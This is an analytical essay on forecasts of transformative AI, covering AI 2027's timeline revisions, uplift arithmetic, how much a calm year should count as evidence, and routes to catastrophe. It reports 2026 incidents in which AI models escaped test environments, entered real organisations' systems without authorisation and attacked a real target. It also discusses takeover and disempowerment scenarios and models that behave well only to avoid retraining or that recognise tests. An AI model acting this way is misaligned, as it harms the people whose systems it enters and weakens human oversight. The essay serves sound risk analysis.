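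Insiders also disagree with each other, even within one company. Moll and Imas quote two people at Anthropic. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, speaks of growth of 10 to 15 percent a year. Sholto Douglas, a researcher, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas take to mean growth of 100 percent a year.

Cunningham's two camps are a useful description of how opinion divides, but they are poor evidence of who is right. The number of people in each camp mostly reflects how they came to be in it. People who expect enormous effects are more likely to join an AI company, and they may profit if others believe them. Economists train on a century of data in which growth hardly changed.

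### How far dates depend on the question

Most AI specialists who answer surveys put human-level AI decades away, though their dates have been moving closer. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of thousands of AI researchers whose median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. The same researchers' median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Adoption could reasonably take some years, but 69 is a lot if the machines are also better than people at the work of adoption. Question wording alone can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years.

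In the expert panel's spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defines this as a commercial system that beats nine out of ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times their cost. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. Combining the experts' two answers gives roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050 and 20 percent by 2039.

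The panel's near-term forecasts have held up poorly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came less than a year after the paper. The median expert was right to think a solution more likely than not, but spread that probability over 15 years.

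In spring 2026, experts expected AI's longest time horizon at 80 percent reliability to be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. At METR's latest doubling time, going from three hours to eight would take about five months.

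These misses are all in the same direction, so the panel's later dates are probably too late as well. The misses don't show how much too late, because the definition of general intelligence includes work that no computer can score. The definition also requires the panellists to agree that a system qualifies, which may happen some time after the system exists.

### The scenario with a date

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and their co-authors at the AI Futures Project, is the most detailed forecast of an early break. It describes AI progress from 2025, reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. AI agents first automate programming, then AI research, and each generation designs a more capable successor whose aims people don't control. In one ending, the AI kills everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline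 for its possible destruction of humanity*. In the other, people keep control of the AI, but a small group of executives and officials holds most of the power.

When AI 2027 was published, the team's median forecasts were later than the date in the title. *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 by then, and his colleagues' medians ranged into the early 2030s. It suggests reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning that about four in five of the outcomes the team considered would be slower.

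Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own forecasts in February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, and estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, the takeoff that fills 2027 in the scenario would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August the estimate had risen to between 70 and 90 percent, depending on the measures and how one averages them (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

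Their largest error was expecting AI to matter far more to the public by then. The survey they chose to track this showed no progress, though they think it may have been a bad measure. They also judged that China had not consolidated its AI companies as the scenario described. Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up research, lagged well behind the average, partly because they had overestimated it at the start. This error matters most because uplift drives the scenario's second half.

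The team's own dates have moved in both directions.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028, for an intelligence explosion | 2030, for a superhuman coder |
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029, for the Automated Coder | Early 2032, for the Automated Coder |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028, same milestone | Mid-2030, same milestone |
| November 2026 | Probably 2027, for a Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027, same milestone |

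The milestones differ, so only the second and third rows are directly comparable. In January, newspapers reported the shift to later dates as a retreat, and the Irish Examiner gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. Three months later, the team had reversed most of that shift. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes this mainly to faster growth in METR's time horizons. But Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that judgment alone brings the date forward by about six months.

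### Extrapolating uplift

By August the team preferred to forecast from uplift, since nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. Their simplest version takes three numbers. An uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help, so they track uplift minus one, which is the part AI adds, and assume that it grows exponentially:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

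Kokotajlo put present coding uplift at 2x, the uplift needed for the Automated Coder at 20x, and the doubling time at five months. The uplift above the 1x baseline must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counted from August 2026, that would put the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

If present uplift is only 1.2x, the top of the range in METR's later trial, the added part has to grow from 0.2 to 19. That takes about 6.6 doublings, or 33 months, and moves the date to May 2029. The table gives the wait in months for other combinations.

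| Present uplift | Doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 31 | 44 | 89 |
| 1.2x | 23 | 33 | 66 |
| 2x | 15 | 21 | 42 |
| 4x | 9 | 13 | 27 |

If everyone accepts the doubling time, a large disagreement about how useful AI is now shifts the forecast by only a year or so, so the doubling time is the first assumption a skeptic would want to check. Raising the target to 32x, the figure in the team's full model, adds less than four months.

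The doubling time comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. At face value, AI's added part (the uplift above 1x) grew 12-fold, doubling about every two months. The team lengthened this doubling time to allow for an unusually large jump in capability and for the views of other researchers. Small errors in the early surveys can change the estimate a great deal, because the added part was still small. If everyone had exaggerated by a fifth, the true figures would be 1.04x and 3.33x, and the added part would have grown 56-fold. Correcting for the exaggeration would therefore make progress look faster.

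### The November revision

METR's study of Anthropic changed the forecast again within days. Most of METR's team read the study as showing progress at about twice the old rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration and calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. By that estimate, progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given such a speed-up less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November.

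All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. A company with this technology would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI leads gives late 2027. Self-reported uplift gives mid-2028. Nearly all of these dates rest on the records of a single company, and several on the same METR report, so they do not independently confirm one another. METR warned that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from that report had more than one plausible interpretation. Cotra also found that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence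 within a year, but she worked from the same report, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on her draft.

The earliest date, February 2027, comes from running the team's full model and keeping only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up. This treats the speed-up as evidence that progress is following one of the model's rare fast simulations. But the model gave that result a probability of less than 4 percent, so it is also evidence that the model is wrong. If the model is wrong, its fast simulations are no better a guide than its slow ones. The team looked for the error but could not reach a firm conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and said that the modelling might contain mistakes.

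### What a good record can show

Kokotajlo's views on this question deserve more attention than most people's. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast in which text predictors became chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves, then agents. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the forecast's technical predictions held up, including the approximate size of the largest training run of 2024, but most of its predictions about politics and culture did not. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, also had a social prediction as its worst miss, on public attention. Whether a transformation comes as a sudden break depends partly on how governments, firms and voters respond to it, and he has found those responses hardest to predict.

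Correct predictions about capability also can't show which view of the last stage is right if the rival views agree about the earlier stages. Moll and Imas accept that capability is exploding and still expect growth of 4 to 5 percent. Every impressive model released so far is consistent with both their forecast and Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's record is a good reason to prefer his dates for the next coding milestone over those of someone who expected AI to stall. It is much weaker evidence about whether automated research will keep accelerating once people are no longer involved, because no forecast of that kind has ever been tested.

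Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament both underestimated progress in AI. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to AI advances that later happened, while experts gave 24.6 percent. This comparison favors high forecasts because it includes only advances that happened, so a person who answered 100 percent to every question would have beaten both groups. Across all 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, on AI and other subjects, the two groups did about equally well.

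Forecasters who do well on ordinary questions may not do well on unfamiliar ones. Alexander (2026) raises this doubt about AI forecasters in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. They now match the best people on elections and similar events, but their skill at questions like "if this happens, what follows?" has not yet been shown. The same doubt applies to human forecasters, because they practise on events that resolve within months and resemble earlier ones, while a transformation of the world economy has no recent equivalent.

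The AI Futures Project's dates are conditional in this way. Since August the team has assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and for the November dates it assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. Before August its supporting documents implied that the dates allowed for political and other non-technical delays, though some members were already assuming none. Part of the difference between the earlier and later dates may therefore come from the change in assumptions.

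The condition that nobody slows down makes a large difference to the forecast. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 40 percent chance that governments or companies slow down enough to prevent it. The chance that it arrives in 2027 is then 42 percent. The forecasters want the chance of such a slowdown to be as high as possible, and they published the revision partly to argue for an industry-wide pause. If they succeeded, the forecast would never be tested.

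Even a missed date might not show that the forecast was wrong. If 2027 ended without such a system and one company had held back a model for three months of safety checks, people could argue over whether that counted as a substantial slowdown. The economists' main forecast of American growth in 2030 makes no exception for a slowdown. If an automated researcher arrived in 2027 and growth in 2030 were still near 2.5 percent, Kokotajlo would have been right about the technology, and the economists would have been right about the economy, at least until then.

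## Whether a calm present or early accidents tell us what is coming

Most people in late 2026 have much the same work and routines as a year earlier. Some take this calm as a sign that no transformation is close, while some people who fear AI find it ominous. Simple arithmetic shows how far the calm supports either conclusion.

### What one ordinary year is worth

Suppose someone gives a 20 percent chance that transformative AI arrives soon, with a visible run-up, a 20 percent chance that it arrives soon and suddenly, and a 60 percent chance that it doesn't arrive soon. A year then passes in which output and employment stay within their usual ranges, as they did in the American figures for 2026. How much this should change the person's estimates depends on how likely such a year was in each of the three cases.

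A run-up would probably have disturbed the year, so an illustrative chance of an ordinary one is 30 percent. If a sudden break is coming, the year stays ordinary unless the break arrives, so the illustrative figure is 95 percent. The same figure is reasonable if no transformation is near, because a war or a banking crisis can upset a year for reasons unrelated to AI. The updated probability of each outcome is its starting probability times the chance of an ordinary year under that outcome, divided by the sum of the three products.

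| Outcome | Before | Chance of an ordinary year | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near transformation, visible run-up | 20% | 0.30 | 0.06 | 7% |
| Near transformation, sudden break | 20% | 0.95 | 0.19 | 23% |
| Neither | 60% | 0.95 | 0.57 | 70% |

The chance of a near transformation falls from 40 percent to about 30. The share of that chance that comes from a sudden break rises from 50 to 76 percent. After a calm year, the person should think a near transformation less likely, but expect less notice if it comes.

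A second ordinary year would bring the total probability of transformation to 27 percent and the sudden share of it to 91 percent. Calm is as likely before a sudden break as in a world with no transformation, so the ratio between those two possibilities stays at one to three. With these inputs, the total therefore can't fall below 25 percent, however long the calm lasts.

That floor disappears if "near" has a fixed time limit, such as five years. If a sudden break is equally likely in each of those years, the chance of getting through the first year without one is 80 percent instead of 95, and five ordinary years rule the break out. The next table shows the result after one ordinary year if a single assumption changes.

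| Assumption changed | Near transformation | Sudden break's share of it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 76% |
| Starting belief is 35% run-up, 5% sudden break | 21% | 31% |
| Starting belief is 5% run-up, 35% sudden break | 38% | 96% |
| A run-up leaves the year ordinary 10% of the time | 27% | 90% |
| A run-up leaves the year ordinary 70% of the time | 37% | 58% |
| A sudden break leaves the year ordinary 80% of the time | 28% | 73% |

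How much a calm year should reassure someone depends mostly on how likely they already thought a run-up was compared with a sudden break. Someone who expected a run-up should be much less worried after a calm year, but someone who always expected a sudden break has learned almost nothing. Those starting probabilities have to come from the arguments about thresholds and feedback loops, not from the arithmetic.

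The next most important input is the probability that a year would look calm even during a run-up to transformative AI. Thirty percent suits a run-up that is well under way. But in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, the economy looks ordinary until the end of 2027. For a run-up like that, 70 percent or more would be fairer, and the calm of 2026 would be very weak evidence against it.

Calm was also only one of the things observed that year. In the same year, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, and most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If such developments were twice as likely when transformation was near as when it was not, the 30 percent rises to 47 percent, which is above the starting estimate.

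### The missing fire alarm

In 1968 the psychologists Latané and Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Of the students sitting alone, 75 percent reacted, compared with only 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, uses the experiment to explain what fire alarms do. A ringing alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door, because most alarms are false. People leave the building anyway, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it and that nobody will look foolish for leaving. He argues that there will be no such alarm for artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities across the board), and that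 somebody will always be able to explain away each advance, as they can with smoke.

Yudkowsky's historical examples are people who should have known better than anyone. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. People had also said "fifty years" when flight really was fifty years away. Yudkowsky argues that not knowing how to do something feels the same whether it is two years away or fifty, so a confident forecast of "decades away" is weak evidence of when it will happen.

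He adds that a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, while everyone else judges how close it is by what they know. By the last few months, Fermi could see how to build his reactor, but a physicist outside the project could not and would have kept giving the old answer. The same gap exists today between AI companies and people who see only released models.

At one conference, after several well-known AI researchers had agreed that human-level AI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people made tentative suggestions: a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything, and a score of 80 or 90 percent on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The best score on that test was then between 50 and 60 percent, and a few months later a new paper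 reported about 70. Yudkowsky concluded that the panel's long forecasts had not come from any model of progress, since someone with a model that could rule things out for ten years should easily be able to rule something out for two.

A reader's comment below the essay shows that even a perfect forecaster might have no warning to give. If you roll a twenty-sided die until it lands on 1, you should expect to need 20 more rolls however many you have already made, so the correct estimate is still 20 immediately before the 1 comes up. A sudden break could be just as hard to foresee if it depended on somebody having one missing idea, whereas progress that depends on many small improvements would give some warning because people can count them.

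Nine years later, part of the argument has held up well. Yudkowsky imagined critics near the end still pointing out that no AI wrote computer science papers or held a truly sensible conversation. AI now does both, and experts still disagree by a factor of ten or more about its effect on growth. But he also expected people to remain roughly as uncertain until very near the end. Either he was wrong about that or the end is near, because opinion has moved a great deal since 2017 and the heads of several AI companies now ask for slower development.

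Grace (2021) doubts that fire alarms work as he describes, even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was ringing. All ten people who died in a 1979 fire at a British Woolworths had been in its restaurant, where some customers wanted to finish their meals.

Grace thinks concern usually builds gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. Worry about the ozone layer grew this way. So did worry in the 1970s about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, which a few scientists voiced first, despite opposition from others. Neither case needed a single event that convinced everybody. Grace agrees with Yudkowsky that fear of looking frightened makes people react too slowly, but not that it paralyses them.

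Grace also points out that people build fire alarms. People write evacuation rules long before any smoke appears, so a rule doesn't make its author look scared, and it gives everyone else a reason to leave that doesn't depend on their own fear. AI companies have tried this with safety thresholds. Anthropic's threshold of doubled research progress is an alarm in her sense, but when the company came close to it, people argued over whether the true figure was 1.97 or 2. A threshold works better if someone outside the company measures whether it has been reached.

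### When calm counts as a bad sign

In February 1942 a questioner at a congressional hearing pointed out to Earl Warren, then a senior California official, that Japanese Americans had committed no sabotage. Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it convinced him that they were waiting for a coordinated attack. The government later interned them. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (Read the Sequences) uses his testimony to illustrate a mistake in probability. Saboteurs might well lie low for a while, but people who aren't saboteurs are even more likely to commit no sabotage. The lack of sabotage should therefore have lowered his suspicion, if only slightly.

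*Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the general rule that your current belief must equal the average of the beliefs you might end up with, weighted by how likely each is. Opposite outcomes therefore can't both be evidence for the same claim. Witch trials broke this rule when an accused woman's flight was taken as proof of her guilt, but if she stayed, the devil was said to have held her there.

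The earlier example is consistent with this rule. The person had an 82 percent chance of seeing an ordinary year, which lowers their probability of a near transformation to 30 percent, and an 18 percent chance of seeing a strange one, which would have raised it to 83 percent. The weighted average is 40 percent, the starting figure. Anyone who would have treated a strange 2026 as evidence of a coming transformation has to count an ordinary 2026 as evidence against one.

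An ordinary year can slightly raise the estimated risk of catastrophe even though it makes transformation less likely. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent after a sudden break, 5 percent after a visible run-up, which leaves time to react, and 1 percent without a transformation. The total risk is then 5.6 percent before the ordinary year and 5.7 percent after it, because a sudden break now accounts for more of the remaining chance of transformation. If both kinds of transformation carried a 10 percent risk, the same year would lower the total from 4.6 to 3.7 percent.

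This reasoning differs from Warren's because the opposite evidence would have led to the opposite conclusion. With the 20 and 5 percent figures, a strange year would have lowered the risk of catastrophe to 5.2 percent. Somebody who finds the present calm alarming should therefore accept that mass unemployment and 10 percent growth would have reassured them a little, though few people who make the argument would say so.

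*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting against them. The book treats this as weak evidence that AI is safe, because companies train their chatbots to seem friendly. The paper replies that, by the same reasoning, bringing home-made cookies to the office would be weak evidence of kindness, since a poisoner would also seem generous.

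Suppose an AI with hidden hostile aims would behave well in 90 percent of the situations people have checked, and a harmless one in 99 percent. Someone who thought the two equally likely should then lower the chance of hidden aims from 50 to 48 percent after seeing good behaviour in one such situation. More checks of the same kind would soon add little, because an AI that passes one will probably pass the next. Yudkowsky and Soares may therefore call good behaviour weak evidence, but not dismiss it entirely, especially as they count bad behaviour in tests as support for their view.

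### February 2020 and the gentle singularity

*Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026) is the best-known warning against trusting the calm. Matt Shumer, who runs a small AI company, asked readers in February 2026 to remember February 2020, when a few people were worried about a virus overseas and stockpiling seemed eccentric. About three weeks later, he wrote, the whole world had changed. He thought AI was in the same "this seems overblown" phase. His evidence was mainly his own work, in which he described an app to an AI, left for four hours and came back to a finished product.

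Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, objects that a virus spreads regardless of institutions, while AI has to pass through markets, procurement, regulation and liability law. Fortune published a reply by Chilson and Frazier (2026) nine days after Shumer's article appeared there. The only point of agreement in its headline was that something big was happening.

AI is also advancing much more slowly than an outbreak spreads. An outbreak that doubles every three days grows 128-fold in three weeks. At METR's latest rate, AI's time horizon would take about two years to grow that much. Shumer himself repeated a forecast of one to five years for most office professions, which is far too slow to resemble March 2020. Ten months later, the American economy still looks ordinary. That is evidence against a three-week collapse of daily life, but hardly any evidence against a change over five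 years.

February 2020 is also a selective example, because that scare came true. Health officials have warned of many other outbreaks that most people never had to think about again, and the months of those warnings felt the same at the time. Most people were calm in February 2020 because they hadn't looked at the case numbers, so their calm was no evidence about the virus. The comparison supports only a smaller claim, that the calm of people who last tried a chatbot in 2023 is no evidence about AI.

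Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects most people to find the change ordinary even while it is happening. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he wrote that the takeoff had started and was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He observed that people who are amazed that AI can write a good paragraph soon wonder when it will write a good novel. He thinks people will still love their families and swim in lakes in the 2030s, even if whole classes of jobs have disappeared.

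He describes progress as a curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, which is true of exponential growth. If something doubles every year and stands at 100, it rose by 50 last year and will rise by 100 next year. Those proportions are the same at every point, so seeing a steep rise ahead doesn't tell you where on the curve you are.

If Altman is right, people's feelings are nearly useless as evidence. If a year during a run-up still had a 90 percent chance of feeling ordinary to most people, a year that felt ordinary would lower the chance of a near transformation only from 40 to 39 percent. Statistics are a better guide because people can get used to 15 percent growth, but it would still appear in the national accounts.

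In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz objects that Altman tries in his essay to persuade readers that everything will be fine when, in Mowshowitz's view, by default it won't be. Altman does say that the industry must first solve alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue what people want. But a description of how the change will feel is no evidence that anyone will solve it, because a transition could feel gentle until it goes wrong.

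### The accidents and warnings of 2026

Some AI safety researchers have argued that if takeoff is fast, the danger will never look much more obvious than it does now. Systems would go from being too weak to cause serious trouble to being too strong to stop before many people had seen anything go wrong. In a slow takeoff, milder versions of the same problems would appear first in ordinary products, and companies would work on them for commercial reasons. If the danger became much more obvious, that would therefore be evidence for a slow takeoff.

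By most standards 2026 was such a year. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* reports that one of OpenAI's test agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own security tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case.

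People inside the industry had also begun to ask for a slower pace. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, signed in July by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, asked the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September OpenAI shelved a model planned for October because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported.

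Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown that month, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed mandatory risk assessments, evaluators stationed inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

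Some of these actions are better evidence of worry than others. A chief executive can easily call for regulation in public, and the regulation may hurt smaller competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Holding back a finished model costs money and lets rivals catch up, so OpenAI's decision is better evidence that the people with the test results were worried. It is also an example of the kind of alarm Grace describes, because the company set a standard beforehand and then followed it. The decision stopped only that model, and OpenAI continued its programme, releasing a later model in November.

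So the danger did become more obvious while output and most jobs stayed ordinary. Companies were testing their models hard enough to produce accidents well before those models had changed the economy, so obvious danger and economic change, which the original argument linked, can arrive separately. A fast takeoff by Christiano's criterion could therefore still follow, because his criterion concerns output. The events of 2026 do count against a sudden break in which nobody sees anything alarming beforehand.

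#### Warnings or engineering failures?

McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, sees the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as failures of containment, a problem that long-established security practice already covers. The Anthropic tests support his view. The models were doing hacking exercises with their usual safeguards switched off, and their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic called this a "failure of operational security", according to TechSpot.

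But the misconfiguration explains only how the models reached real systems, not what they did there. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. A careful human tester who noticed the same signs would have stopped and asked.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case that is harder to blame on a faulty setup, because the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model took a series of unauthorised actions online, though the institute said that no harm resulted. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that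 such an attack would be harmful.

The incidents were therefore both engineering failures and early warnings. Better isolation would have prevented the ones at Anthropic but would not have fixed the models' judgment. A product that works for customers on the open internet also can't be isolated.

The early accidents are much weaker evidence about how common such behaviour is. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But in most of those runs the model may have had no opportunity to behave this way, so the low rate isn't reassuring. We would need to know how often a model went ahead when it could reach a real target, and we can't work that out from six cases found by looking for trouble.

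Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asks whether the disclosure reflected real worry or marketing, since being able to break into companies also makes a model look impressive. It quotes Anthropic's warning against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents. Anthropic has since signed an agreement that lets METR investigate, see more records, and talk to employees, who may share confidential information.

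### Three routes to catastrophe

Accidents like these are far less severe than a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes that people often confuse: human extinction, in which everyone dies; irreversible collapse, in which people survive but can never rebuild a viable civilisation; and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but lose all real influence over the future.

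They also insist that each step from an accident to one of these outcomes needs its own evidence. Their illustrative sequence has six steps: a hazardous process has real effects, the effects spread widely, attempts to stop them fail, a catastrophe for civilisation follows, recovery fails, and the loss becomes permanent. If each step had a 50 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a 1.6 percent chance, rising to 53 percent if each step had a 90 percent chance. The incidents of 2026 provide evidence about the first step and almost none about the later ones.

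| Route | What goes wrong | What most people would see a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden break | A system, or whoever controls it, takes power before anyone can respond | Ordinary life, perhaps with reports of accidents |
| Visible run-up | Widely used systems fail, or people misuse them, faster than institutions can adapt | Rapid growth, lost jobs and repeated accidents |
| No break | People slowly lose influence as AI takes over work and decisions | Ordinary life, possibly with rising incomes |

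A run-up gives people time to learn from mistakes, but also many more chances to make them. If companies release twenty successive systems and each has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 18 percent. A long record of harmless releases may also persuade people that the warnings were exaggerated, and by then they would depend on the systems too much to turn them off.

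#### Losing influence without a break

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that needs neither a jump in capability nor an AI that seeks power. The paper assumes that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the American economy, and workers have received about 60 percent of its income for over a century. Governments depend on taxes from people who can strike, protest or leave.

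If AI replaces human labour, states and companies depend less on people. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions lose business to companies that don't. Voters could try to stop this, but by then the firms that benefit would have more money to influence politics and public opinion. Even the expectation of automation contributes, because firms and students stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace.

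In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people get richer while losing power. If output grows by 4 percent a year and total pay by 2 percent, after fifty years workers earn 2.7 times as much as now, but their share of income has fallen from 60 to 23 percent. No single year would feel like a crisis. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

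A calm economy is no evidence against this route, since growth and apparent prosperity are part of it. Workers' share of American business output is already at a record low. The theory predicts this, but a strong year for profits would also lower the share, so it would take a long decline to tell which explanation is right.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include every feedback that makes things worse and none that would resist it. He argues that people losing their livelihoods and their votes would organise, and that societies rarely slide into disaster without conflict. He is right that a model of society ought to include opposition. But opposition would also have to succeed to prevent disaster, and Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why that would get harder the longer people waited.

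Jedlička describes another way the calm could end, which he calls a social singularity. If enough people believe that a transformation is close, their reaction could itself cause a sudden break, much as customers who believe a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. This would need no new AI capability, so tests of AI models would not reveal it in advance, though surveys of people's expectations might.

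### The case that no catastrophe is coming

Barnett and colleagues make the most direct argument that AI will turn out safe. They work at Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer. Cars, aeroplanes and electricity became safer because people used them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. They argue that language models have followed the same path, becoming far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without anyone fully solving alignment.

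Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this method fails at the point where AI becomes able to kill everyone, because nobody can learn from that mistake. Barnett and colleagues question whether there is such a point. They compare AI systems to Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but far too weak to conquer the world. They expect AI systems to spend a long time in that middle range, and people could correct them throughout. Slow adoption would help, because it gives institutions longer to adapt.

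This argument is strong if progress is gradual but much weaker if AI passes through the middle range in a few months, so it can't show that a fast takeoff would be safe. It also assumes that people notice the failures. A commenter on the essay points out that some dangerous behaviour, such as an AI behaving well only to avoid retraining, may not appear until systems are good at it. Companies also have more reason to fix faults their customers complain about than faults nobody has seen.

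The events of 2026 partly support the optimists. The companies disclosed their incidents and changed their procedures, and none of the incidents was close to a catastrophe. But Anthropic found its first cases only when it searched old records after OpenAI had admitted to a similar one, so the correction started late and partly by luck.

When the UK AI Security Institute replayed its scenario with newer Claude models, the models attacked less often, as we would expect if developers were learning from mistakes. The models also said more often that they were being tested. Better training could explain the fall in attacks, but so could a better ability to recognise tests. To find out which, researchers would need a scenario that the models can't distinguish from real work, and such a scenario gets harder to build as the models improve.
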